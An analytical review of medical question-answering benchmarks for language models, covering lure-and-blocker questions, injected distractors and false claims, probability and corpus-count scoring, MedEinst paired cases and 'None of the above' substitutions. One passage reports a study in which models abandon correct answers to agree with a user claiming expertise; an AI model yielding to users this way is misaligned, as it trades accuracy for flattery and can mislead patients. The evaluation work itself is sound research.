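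The sampling of content differs just as much. There is no blueprint of situations in which a familiar medical rule fails, and a third of mARC-QA comes from only three ideas. A score of 50% therefore means that a model avoided the traps in half of the questions its writers thought of, and doesn't estimate how often the model would go wrong with patients. Suppose a model is right in 95% of ordinary cases and 50% of cases with a blocker. Its overall accuracy is 94.96% if one case in a thousand has a blocker, and 90.5% if one in ten does. Nobody knows the actual proportion, and it surely varies between clinics.

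In other respects, these questions differ from ordinary ones only in degree. NBME wants distractors plausible enough to entice people who do not know the answer, and it tells writers to focus on areas where doctors often make reasoning mistakes. The guidelines that Haladyna and colleagues reviewed recommend building distractors from typical student errors. They also recommend using unfamiliar material to test higher-level learning, which is close to what Kim and colleagues were trying to provide. The main difference is that a lure, unlike an ordinary distractor, is meant to catch people who have the knowledge but apply the usual rule too quickly, rather than people who lack it, although many exam questions catch both groups.

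Ordinary wrong options also lead models to miss the right answer. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of wrong options in MedQA questions. Qwen 2.5 72B, a large model, lost 7 points of accuracy when the number rose from one to two and another 4 when it rose to three. A much smaller version lost 14 and then 7. Part of the drop is expected because the accuracy of random guessing would also fall, from 50% to 33% and then 25%.

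The option to "acquire more clinical data" departs further from exam practice because it commits the test-taker to much less than a specific answer would. Exam writers often ask for the next step in diagnosis, but they list specific tests, such as drawing fluid from a swollen knee. NBME even advises replacing "None of the above" with a definite statement, such as that the patient needs no drug treatment.

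The wording of such an option may affect the score. Guo and colleagues also replaced the correct answer in difficult published cases with a way to decline. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" in just over half of the cases, "I don't know" in 25% and "I need assistance" in 20%. None of these phrases is the same as a request for more data, so the result is only suggestive. Still, some models may miss these mARC-QA questions because they avoid options that sound unsure, whatever the stem contains.

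### Rare facts, irrelevant text and false claims

Researchers have also made medical questions harder in ways that are easy to confuse with this design, such as testing rare knowledge. *RareLens* (2026) introduces a dataset of 42,836 rare-disease cases covering more than 7,000 conditions. A doctor who fails to recognise one of these diseases may never have learned about it, so a reference book could help, but it is unlikely to help with the question about a zippered mouth.

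MedXpertQA is a less clear-cut example. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, collected 37,543 questions, many from the exams that specialists take, and kept 4,460. They dropped questions that people or models found easy, removed distractors that few people had chosen, and expanded the text questions to ten options. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from specialist content, but their filter may also have favoured lures. It used the Brier score, which for each question is

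*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)²

where *N* is the number of options, *y*ᵢ is 1 for the key and 0 for every other option, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the share of people who chose option *i*. Suppose half of the test-takers choose the key in a question with five options. If the other half all choose the same distractor, *B* is (0.25 + 0.25)/5, or 0.10. If they spread evenly over four distractors, *B* is about 0.06. Zuo and colleagues counted a higher score as harder, so a question with one very popular wrong answer had a better chance of staying in.

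Another approach adds irrelevant text to an existing question. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, had GPT-4o take a term from a wrong option and write a sentence that used it but had no bearing on the patient. One question, about a man with slurred speech who smells of alcohol, gained a sentence about his aunt's friend, who carries candy because of her low blood sugar. GPT-4o then concluded that the man himself had low blood sugar. Accuracy fell by as much as 17.9%, though proprietary models lost only about 4% on average.

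In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) strengthened the added sentences by generating several for each wrong option and keeping the one that most misled a reference model. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost 19 to 32 points. They chose the targeted option 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as before. In one case, a model's written reasoning called a remark about a parrot's teardrop-shaped feathers a red herring, then used it as a clue to choose "teardrop cells". Exam habits may explain part of this effect, since details in exam questions are usually there for a reason.

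A third approach is to supply false information. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added a single false medical claim in support of one wrong option, and mean accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. When the models instead saw a true statement for the correct option and false ones for all the others, accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without any claims.

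Pressure from a user can have a similar effect. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, by adding a user's incorrect suggestion to MedQA questions. DeepSeek V3.1 lost 4 points when the user only gave an opinion and 20 when the user claimed to be a medical expert. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b lost less than 2 points in either case.

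One way to tell the designs apart is to delete the unusual sentence. Removing the false claim or the mention of the aunt's friend doesn't change the correct answer, but removing the blocker usually makes the familiar answer correct, or at least much easier to defend.

| Design | Why it is hard | What the test-taker must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lure and blocker | Common facts need an uncommon inference | Use the unusual detail | mARC-QA, from Kim and colleagues |
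| Rare fact | Few people have learned the fact | Know it | Rare-disease cases in *RareLens*; in part, MedXpertQA from Zuo and colleagues |
| Irrelevant text | An added sentence hints at a wrong option | Ignore the sentence | MedDistractQA, from Vishwanath and colleagues |
| Misinformation or user pressure | A false claim or a user's opinion supports a wrong option | Reject it | MedMisBench, from Zhou and colleagues; the sycophancy test by Christophe and colleagues |

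A model that does well on one of these tests may not do well on another. Some of the false claims in MedMisBench are invented exceptions to medical rules, and they made models abandon 64.1% of the answers they had first got right. Those questions require a model to keep the usual rule despite an unusual statement, while mARC-QA requires it to drop the usual rule because of one. A model that gave more weight to anything unusual could therefore improve on mARC-QA and get worse on MedMisBench. To do well on both, it would have to accept unusual facts about the patient but check unusual claims about medicine against what it already knows.

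## How can an author show that the wrong answer is the more probable text?

In mARC-QA, Kim and colleagues place the correct answer among options with a "high likelihood of token completion", which they attribute to how often those options appear in training text. They rely on physicians' expertise to find such options and report no probability or text count for any of them. Their claim that these options are likely completions is therefore a hypothesis about each of the 100 questions. If a model picks a wrong answer that wasn't the more probable text, a preference for familiar completions can't explain the mistake.

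"More probable" is also ambiguous, because the lure may be probable after the cue alone or after the whole stem, including the blocker. The design requires the first, because the default rule depends on the cue alone. Showing the second nearly restates the result, since a model that picks its own most probable option will pick the lure exactly when the lure is more probable. To avoid this circularity, an author can take the probabilities from a model that is not under test, preferably an open one trained only on next-token prediction, or count words in a body of text.

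### Scoring an option

A program can give an open model the stem *x*, add an option *y* made of *L* tokens, and read off the probability of each token in turn. The probability of the whole option is the product of these numbers, so its logarithm is a sum:

log *P*(*y* | *x*) = Σⱼ log *P*(*y*ⱼ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁)

Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, which puts long options at a disadvantage. The usual remedy is the length-normalised score, the average per token:

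*A*(*y*) = (1/*L*) log *P*(*y* | *x*)

An option's wording also affects its probability. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may well favour a bath, but most of that probability goes to "bathtub", which is not an option, and the rarely written "whirlpool bath" can lose to "puddle". Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral text *x*₀, such as "the answer is:".

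*M*(*y*) = log [*P*(*y* | *x*) / *P*(*y* | *x*₀)]

This score measures how much the stem raises the option's probability. The correction could matter for mARC-QA, where the right answer is often a request for more data. Holtzman and colleagues note that models often assign a high probability to generic replies such as "I don't know". If models do the same for "acquire more clinical data", the right answer could be the more probable text under the uncorrected score.

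No single score works best on every question set. With the largest GPT-3 model, Holtzman and colleagues measured 33% accuracy on one set of science questions using raw probability, 44% using the average per token and 58% using the correction for wording. On a set of story continuations, the same three scores gave 58%, 77% and 54%. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such evaluations, also reports that the best score varies by question set. An author should therefore choose the score in advance or report all three.

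Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, avoid the wording problem by listing the options and reading the probability of each letter. That measures which option a model would choose, not how probable its text is. They also compute how evenly the probability left over after the top choice spreads across the other options:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ / log₂(*k* − 1)

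Here *k* is the number of options and *p*ᵢ is each remaining option's share of the leftover probability. An even spread gives 1. With five options, shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.12, as a strong lure would when the model still answers correctly. However, Song and Park found almost no correlation between different models' values for the same question, so one model's value is weak evidence about a particular lure.

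Another of their tests would be easy to adapt. They replaced all the wrong options in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, with names of cities, and average accuracy rose from 60% to 99%. An author could replace only the familiar wrong answer, then only another wrong option, and compare the gains in accuracy.

### A worked example

In the example of the cyclist who lost his spleen in childhood, the familiar wrong answer is "Spleen" and the correct answer is "Left kidney". The numbers here are invented.

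Suppose "Spleen" is one token for a model and "Left kidney" is two. After the full stem, the model gives the lure, "Spleen", a probability of 0.20. It gives "Left" 0.10 and then "kidney" 0.80, so the key, "Left kidney", has a probability of 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. Without the sentence about the operation and the scan, the lure has a probability of 0.60 and the key 0.03. After the neutral text, the probabilities are 0.002 and 0.0004, respectively.

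| Score | Lure, no blocker | Key, no blocker | Lure, full stem | Key, full stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Average log-probability per token | −0.51 | −1.75 | −1.61 | −1.26 |
| Corrected for wording | 5.70 | 4.32 | 4.61 | 5.30 |

Without the blocker, the lure leads on every score, so this model has the default rule. With the blocker, the lure leads on raw probability but trails on the other two scores. An author could therefore truthfully report that the lure is the more probable text or that it is not, depending on the score used.

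The effect of the blocker is easier to pin down. The lure is 20 times as probable as the key without it and 2.5 times as probable with it, so the blocker cuts the ratio by a factor of eight. Correcting for wording leaves that factor unchanged, because the neutral probabilities are the same in both versions and cancel out. (Averaging per token does change it.)

### Deleting the blocker

The same comparison works for a commercial model that returns only an answer. The author runs both versions of the question many times and counts how often the model gives the lure as its answer. If the model answers "spleen" when the man still has one and "kidney" when he does not, the lure is its default and the blocker overrides it. If it answers "spleen" in both versions, the lure is its default and the blocker does not override it. If it does not answer "spleen" even when the man has one, the supposed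 lure is not its default.

Any deletion changes the text, so the author also needs a control edit. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports a test of this kind on general questions with supporting passages. Removing the supporting evidence lowered the probability of the supported answer in 90–97% of cases, by 0.29 to 0.61 on average. Adding an irrelevant sentence or removing an irrelevant paragraph changed that probability by less than 0.015 on average. For the cyclist, the author could delete the sentence about his chest X-ray as the control.

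In some mARC-QA questions, the blocker can't be deleted cleanly. In the question about the boy's blood pressure, it is part of an option. The stem about the man without a brain implies the absence in several places, including the name of his syndrome, so deleting one phrase would make the description contradict itself. Authors who plan for the comparison can write both versions from the start, as in the full pairs of *MedEinst* (2026).

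### Counting words in a body of text

Counts give evidence that does not come from a model's own probabilities. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, had GPT-4o extract five findings from each of 719 MedQA questions that ask for a diagnosis. They then searched Dolma, the public text collection on which the model OLMo trained. For each candidate diagnosis *d*, they counted its appearances, *C*(*d*), and its appearances near each finding, *C*(*d*, *x*ᵢ). With *k* findings, the score is

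*S*(*d*) = Σᵢ log(*C*(*d*, *x*ᵢ) + 0.001) − (*k* − 1) log(*C*(*d*) + 0.001)

The sum is high for a diagnosis that often appears near the patient's findings. The second term offsets the advantage of diagnoses that are common everywhere, and the 0.001 avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

Choosing the diagnosis with the highest count score gave 46.7% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo and 20% for guessing. So in ordinary exam questions, the familiar association leads to the correct answer fairly often. In a question with a lure, it should lead to the lure instead, and an author can check whether the lure has the highest count score.

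Jia and colleagues leave negated findings out of the score, so their method would ignore a scan showing no splenic tissue. That makes it useless for answering such a question but convenient for measuring the default rule. If the blocker is phrased positively, as "anencephaly" is, an author would have to remove it by hand. Counts are also weak evidence about why a model answered as it did. Counting and OLMo were both correct on 24.8% of the questions, compared with the 20.6% expected if two methods with those accuracies were unrelated.

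What physicians find familiar may differ a good deal from what is common in training text. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, looked up doctors' abbreviations in training text. "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable", occurs 10,766 times in a collection of hospital discharge notes, but they estimate that only 12 documents in Dolma use it in that sense. A doctor who has read it every day for years could easily assume that it is common in training text too.

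Other people's intuitions about which terms are more common in text are no more reliable. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) showed 106 adults the options of exam questions without the stems and asked which term most people would recognise. Their choices did not match how common the terms are in Wikipedia, and for some exams they tended to choose the less common ones. Zotos and colleagues suggest that writers leave out what everyone knows, and cite a finding that "green banana" is far more frequent in books than "yellow banana". For the same reason, medical texts seldom mention that a patient has a brain.

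The choice of text also matters. In three sets of exam questions, always picking the option most prevalent in Wikipedia beat guessing by up to 9 percentage points. In a larger and more general collection of text, the correct answers were not consistently more prevalent than the wrong ones.

### Rare facts, rare inferences and counterintuitive answers

Even a careful measurement does not show why the correct answer is hard to reach. The answer may require a rare fact, such as a sign of a disease that only a few dozen people have, or a rare inference from common facts, as with the missing brain. It may also be counterintuitive, meaning that people expect something else, even if it is well known. For example, more parents came late when daycare centres in Israel began to fine them for late pickup, a result that is counterintuitive but hardly rare, since economists cite it so often.

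The evidence fairly consistently shows that language models do worse on rare medical facts. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) reports that models' errors on simple medical facts concentrate in categories with rare terms, such as "swallow syncope", which means fainting while swallowing. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), models' accuracy was 8.6 to 25.1 times lower on ultra-rare diseases than on other rare diseases when every case counted equally, but 1.9 to 6.1 times lower when every disease counted equally. Much of the larger gap came from a few famous diseases with many cases. The comparison can't separate rarity among patients from rarity in training text.

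Frequency is much harder to measure for an inference, because the same reasoning can be worded in many different ways. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting artificial tasks into training text at controlled rates. Only the larger models learned the low-frequency tasks, so the rarity of a piece of reasoning matters less as models grow. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models people use for medical questions.

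Kim and colleagues take their hypothesis from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which also concerns rare inferences but is now mostly of historical interest. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and separated how common a task is from how probable its correct output is. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the numbers were changed to 7/5 and 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was probable text and 13% when it was improbable. A mARC-QA question combines the two difficulties, since the reasoning is uncommon and the lure is more probable than the correct answer.

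In a reasoning model, the effect of task rarity shrank more than the effect of output probability. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave similar tasks to an early version of o1. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. A gap between common and rare tasks returned only on harder problems. Output probability still had a large effect, with cipher accuracy ranging from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. If later reasoning models resemble o1 in this, a probable wrong answer should cause more errors than a rare line of reasoning.

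Tests suggest that newer models easily reach a counterintuitive answer as long as the question looks familiar. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook probability exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84% on the counterintuitive set. The models solved most classic paradoxes almost perfectly, but when the researchers changed the story and kept the mathematics the same, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average.

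One of their puzzles has a lure and a blocker much like those in mARC-QA. In the classic Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a sheep, and switching doubles the chance of winning the car. In the altered version, the contestant wants a particular, valuable sheep. The host cannot tell the two sheep apart and happens to reveal the ordinary one. A contestant who picked the valuable sheep (probability 1/3) always sees the ordinary sheep revealed. One who picked the car (1/3) sees it revealed half the time, and one who picked the ordinary sheep never does. The chance that the first pick was right is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6), or 2/3, so the contestant should stay, but several models answered "switch".

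The disguised puzzles are good evidence that familiar wording helps, because the mathematics stays the same, but the size of the effect is less certain. Avena and colleagues report that some stronger models recognised the original puzzle anyway, which would make the measured effect too small. A new story may also be harder to follow for reasons unrelated to familiarity, which would make it too large.

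*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) seems to find the reverse, that a result's intuitiveness affects accuracy but its familiarity does not. Four models had to say what would have happened without each of 40 real policies, whose results were classed as obvious, ambiguous or counterintuitive. The underlying study's citation count had no detectable relation to accuracy (odds ratio 1.08, *p* = 0.84). Asking for step-by-step reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 on obvious cases but only about 5 on counterintuitive ones.

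Neither half of that finding is strong. He included only studies prominent enough to be in the training data, so the citation counts compare famous results with very famous ones. On questions about direction, accuracy was nearly the same for obvious cases (68%) and counterintuitive ones (69%), and GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of the counterintuitive ones right. The wording may explain some of the errors. Because the questions are about what would have happened *without* the policy, a model that identifies the policy's effect but doesn't reverse it will give the wrong direction, even when the effect is obvious.

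### Checks worth reporting

A benchmark paper that calls its lures the more probable text should report the following for each question:

- the probability of the lure and the key without the blocker, from several open models that are not under test, on all three scores
- how often each tested model picks the lure with the blocker, without it, and after a control deletion
- how often the lure and the key appear near the cue in a named body of text
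- whether each tested model knows the necessary facts when asked about them one at a time
- how surprising the key seems to people who did not write the question

The deletion with a control is the most useful of these methods because it tests the blocker directly and does not require access to probabilities. The questions about single facts are the next most useful because they distinguish a rare inference from a rare fact.

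Authors could then test the explanation by checking whether models choose the familiar wrong answer more often when its probability exceeds the right answer's by a larger margin. They should also adjust for how common the words are, as *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) does in a study of everyday reasoning. In that study, models' preference for the right answer predicted human accuracy almost as well after the adjustment as before. In mARC-QA, the analysis would also have to group questions that are variants of the same idea.

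## What is gained by testing two versions of the same question?

In a made-up example, two models take the same set of trap questions, each with five options. The first has the medical knowledge to answer 40% of them, gets those right, and picks at random on the rest, so it should score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20, or 52%. The second has the knowledge to answer all of them but picks the familiar wrong answer on 48%, so it also scores 52%. Scores on only one version of each question can't distinguish these two models.

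Testing two versions of the same question can distinguish between two models that both score 52% on the trap case, the edited version in which a different answer from the familiar one is correct. On the control case, in which the familiar answer is correct, the first model would still score 52%, while the second would score 100%.

A correct answer to the control mainly shows that the model has learned the default rule, not that it has learned everything the trap requires. In the example of the cyclist without a spleen, the control is the same stem with the spleen in place. A model can solve it by associating broken lower left ribs with the spleen, then get the trap version wrong because it hasn't learned where the left kidney lies.

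Pairing questions also makes small samples more informative, because differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. Nananukul and Kejriwal used this design when they gave models the same exam questions with and without answer options. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant for each of the twelve models in their main comparison.

### How MedEinst builds its pairs

Wenting Chen, Zhongrui Zhu and two colleagues presented *MedEinst* at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. They released its 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions under an open licence, so others can recheck them.

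*DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) contains about 1.3 million synthetic patients, each with one of 49 diseases linked to coughs, sore throats or breathing problems. A program chose each patient's disease, then drew symptoms and medical history according to how often they occur with that disease. The average patient has 13 or 14 of these findings. A separate rule-based system from a telemedicine company then used the findings to give each possible disease a probability. The "ground truth" is the disease the program chose at the start, even if the rule-based system gave another disease a higher probability.

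Chen's team turned these records into pairs in four steps:

1. **Filtering.** From 226,814 patients, the team kept those whose true disease and strongest rival had probabilities less than 0.5% apart. The rival later becomes the correct diagnosis in the trap case.
2. **Narration.** A language model turned the list of findings into a first-person description, which is the control case.
3. **Rewriting.** A model picked out the single most important phrase that is typical of the true disease but not of the rival. It then chose a finding of similar weight that is typical of the rival, and rewrote one sentence to swap them. The prompt told it to change nothing else.
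4. **Judging.** GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read the result. The team kept the pair if at least two of them accepted the new diagnosis.

One pair of cases in *MedEinst* describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, stabbing pain on the right side of his chest that gets worse when he breathes in. He is short of breath, with a fast pulse and low oxygen, and someone in his family has had a collapsed lung. In the control case, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the trap case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Such clots can travel, so the correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs.

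Four physicians, each with more than eight years of experience, reviewed a random sample of 1,500 pairs, answering seven yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether both cases were plausible, whether the diagnoses were appropriate and whether the edit was minimal. The team reports that 96.1% of the pairs passed and that the physicians' agreement was substantial (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But a pair had to meet all seven criteria to pass, and only 94.3% met the criterion that pairs failed most often. The pass rate therefore can't be higher than 94.3%, so one of the two percentages must be slightly off.

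### Three scores, and a fourth outcome

Let *N* be the number of pairs and *S* the number of control cases that a model solves. Of those *S* pairs, let *R* be the number whose trap case it also solves, and *T* the number whose trap case it answers with the control's diagnosis. The three scores in *MedEinst* are then

baseline accuracy = *S* / *N*

robust accuracy = *R* / *N*

bias trap rate = *T* / *S*

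GPT-5 has a baseline accuracy of 54.30%, a robust accuracy of 15.78% and a bias trap rate of 51.87%. These percentages have different denominators, so they cannot be added together. GPT-5 solved the control in about 2,923 pairs. On the trap cases in those pairs, it was correct in about 849 (29%), repeated the old diagnosis in about 1,516 (52%) and gave another wrong diagnosis or no usable answer in the remaining 558 (19%).

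The same calculation works for all 15 language models in the results:

| Model | Baseline accuracy (%) | Trap solved (% of solved controls) | Old diagnosis repeated (%) | Other error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.30 | 29 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.58 | 20 | 61 | 19 |
| Kimi K2 | 47.82 | 26 | 47 | 27 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.03 | 16 | 66 | 18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.12 | 26 | 54 | 20 |
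| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.20 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.09 | 29 | 43 | 28 |
| QwQ-32B | 41.05 | 27 | 45 | 28 |
| MedGemma-27B | 40.92 | 29 | 54 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.51 | 28 | 43 | 29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.25 | 29 | 43 | 27 |
| GLM-4.6 | 39.65 | 28 | 48 | 24 |
| Lingshu-32B | 27.68 | 22 | 54 | 24 |
| Lingshu-7B | 14.93 | 21 | 37 | 42 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 6.51 | 18 | 44 | 38 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 solve the trap equally often after solving the control. Claude has a lower bias trap rate, 42.98%, because it more often gives a diagnosis that is wrong in both versions instead of repeating the control's diagnosis. This doesn't help the patient, but it would make Claude look more flexible than GPT-5 to someone who read only the bias trap rate.

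### Do the cases have one right answer?

Chen's team filtered for near-ties so that general probabilities could not settle a case and the model would have to use the specific evidence. However, the probabilities in DDXPlus already account for all of a patient's findings, so a near-tie means that the rule-based system could not distinguish between the two diseases even with the full description. A near-tie is also hard to reconcile with the team's own definition of a control, a typical case in which statistical expectations favour the correct answer.

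Taken at face value, a tie means that even an ideal diagnostician would solve only about half of the controls. The true disease is the one the program happened to choose, and it ranks first for only a little over 70% of all DDXPlus patients. One sample patient from Fansi Tchango and colleagues is a 79-year-old woman with a collapsed lung, but the system gives that diagnosis a probability of 6% and gives unstable angina, a heart condition, 26%. The *MedEinst* filter would have excluded her, but it keeps patients whose evidence is evenly balanced. On this view, GPT-5's 54.30% may be closer to the best achievable score than it looks.

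The ties can't be exact, though. ECR-Agent, a system the team built around Qwen3-32B, looks up medical literature, checks the evidence for each candidate disease and draws on solved training cases. It solved 69.49% of the controls. Some of that gain may come from learning patterns specific to DDXPlus rather than medicine. For example, Fansi Tchango and colleagues raised the rates of very rare diseases so that enough patients in the dataset would have them, which puts a model that relies on real-world frequencies at a disadvantage.

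Ties also change what the bias trap rate means. A model that narrowed every case down to the two tied diseases and picked one at random would solve half of the controls. For half of those, it would then give the old diagnosis in the trap case. Its bias trap rate would be 50%, close to GPT-5's, even though it has no tendency to stick with the old diagnosis.

When GPT-5 solved the control and then named one of the two diseases in the trap case, it chose the old one 64% of the time, more than the 50% expected by chance. The figure is 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A selection effect could explain some of this preference. Counting only solved controls favours cases in which the rest of the description already inclined the model towards the old diagnosis, and the edit doesn't change that part.

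The trap cases are easier to defend than the controls, because even a modest swap of findings should decide a case that starts as a tie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a previous collapsed lung raises the odds of another one over a clot in the lungs fourfold, and that a previous deep vein thrombosis raises the odds of a clot over a collapsed lung fourfold. If the control is an exact tie, removing the first finding makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of the clot, and adding the second makes them 16 to 1.

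That argument depends on the tie being real, and the team did not compute new probabilities for the edited cases. Instead, it asked the three judges whether the evidence made the new diagnosis "plausible and likely". Two diagnoses can both be plausible and likely. It would have been better to ask whether the new diagnosis was now more likely than the old one, preferably without revealing which answer the team wanted. Two of the judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also took the test, and they gave the old diagnosis in more than half of the edited cases whose controls they had solved. Ambiguous cases would produce this result, but it doesn't prove that the cases are ambiguous, since recognising a reasonable diagnosis is easier than finding it.

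The young smoker still has the sudden pain, the smoking habit and the relative with a collapsed lung. *MedEinst* lists his earlier thrombosis as ruling out a collapsed lung, which is a mistake, because people who have had a clot can also have a collapsed lung. The thrombosis is good evidence for an embolism, but it does not rule out the old diagnosis the way the cyclist's missing spleen does. A doctor would order a scan for this patient whichever diagnosis came to mind first.

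GPT-5's written reasoning is also consistent with both explanations. A second copy of GPT-5 classified the errors, and people checked a subset. In over 35% of the errors, the reasoning never mentioned the decisive finding, which is hard to defend. In the rest, the model mentioned the finding but still chose the old diagnosis. Some of those answers may be failures to revise the diagnosis, and others may be defensible interpretations of mixed evidence.

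The benchmark would be much easier to interpret if it included a neutral edit to each control, such as rewording one irrelevant sentence, and if physicians diagnosed the cases without seeing the intended answers. Reviewers judged the pairs, but the results include no physician scores.

A paired test can also measure how far a prediction moves instead of requiring the answer to change. *DeVisE* (2026) changed one detail at a time in intensive care notes, such as the patient's age or a vital sign, and measured the effect on predictions of death and length of stay. A graded measure suits uncertain diagnoses better than a single right answer does.

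### Are stronger models trapped more often?

*MedEinst* summarizes its results as "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness", the idea that better models have learned the usual patterns so thoroughly that they overlook evidence against them. Consistent with this, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the two highest baseline accuracies and bias trap rates above 50%.

The full results support the claim only weakly. Across the 15 models, the correlation between baseline accuracy and bias trap rate is 0.49, and it falls to 0.26 without the two weakest models. Baichuan-M2-32B has the highest trap rate (66.10%) but a baseline well below GPT-5's. Qwen3-14B, MedGemma-27B and Lingshu-32B also have lower baselines than GPT-5 but slightly higher trap rates. The results by model size don't support the claim either. In the Qwen3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model has a trap rate of 54.19%, while the 32-billion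 and 235-billion versions have rates of about 43%.

The remaining correlation arises because weak models often give a diagnosis that is neither the old one nor the new one, and such an answer can't count as trapped. Among answers that name one of the two diseases, the correlation with baseline accuracy is almost exactly zero. Lingshu-7B, which solves 15% of the controls, names the old disease in 63% of these answers, and GPT-5 does in 64%.

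GPT-5 also has the best robust accuracy of the 15. Greater diagnostic skill did not make these models noticeably better at responding to the edit. That is disappointing, but it does not mean that improving the models makes the problem worse. ECR-Agent has both the highest baseline and the lowest trap rate (33.75%), which is evidence against a necessary trade-off, though it had the benefit of training cases built in the same way.

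### Replacing the correct answer with "None"

An easier way to make pairs is to keep the patient's case the same and change only the answer options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers" (NOTA). A clinician then checked whether NOTA was correct, which left 68 questions. Six models answered both versions of each question after writing out their reasoning.

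Every model did worse on the NOTA version, by 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.65% to 83.82%, OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.59% to 79.41%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.88% to 42.65%. The other three models fell by 26, 34 and 37 points, but the article's text and table differ on which drop belongs to which model. The table's confidence limits are also all multiples of 1/74 rather than 1/68, so they probably come from an earlier set of 74 questions.

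Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions of a question, because the clinical reasoning has not changed. They take the drops in score as a sign of pattern matching. Scores fell least for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

Later work confirms the size of the effect on many more questions. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, made the same kind of substitution in 1,259 MedQA questions, with the wording "None of the provided options". Llama 3.3 70B fell from 83.1% to 41.7%, nearly the same result as in the smaller study. Newer models also lost a lot:

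| Model | Original MedQA questions (%) | Correct option replaced by "None" (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4 | 72.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8 | 73.0 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4 | 58.1 | 33.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8 | 61.9 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1 | 41.7 | 41.4 |

To save money, Cocchieri and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at a low reasoning setting and the two GPT-OSS models at a medium one. More reasoning might well have narrowed the gaps. Guo and colleagues also replaced correct answers with "None of the Above". They found that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on these edited questions by 2.4 to 8.5 points on average, depending on the dataset, but barely changed accuracy on the originals.

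The substitution is also much more disruptive than other edits. *ReMedQA* includes seven versions of each question, including one with Roman numerals instead of letters, one with the correct answer always last and one without any options. GPT-5-mini answered all seven versions correctly for 58.0% of the questions, averaged over the benchmark's three groups of exam questions. When the "None" version is excluded, the figure for the remaining six rises to 72.4%.

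Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, found a similar contrast in 23 models that answer without written reasoning. Relabelling or reordering the options hardly changed the best models' accuracy, but most of the 23 had trouble recognising when the correct answer was missing.

### Is it still the same task?

In a single-best-answer question, the test-taker only has to rank the options. When "none of the above" replaces the correct answer, the test-taker must also decide whether the best remaining option is good enough to count as correct, which requires a cutoff that the question doesn't provide.

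In the example Bedi and colleagues give, the original correct answer is "Reassurance". With that option gone, a doctor has to decide that every listed alternative is wrong, not just less suitable than reassurance. A student or a model trained on thousands of exam questions might reasonably choose the least bad option instead.

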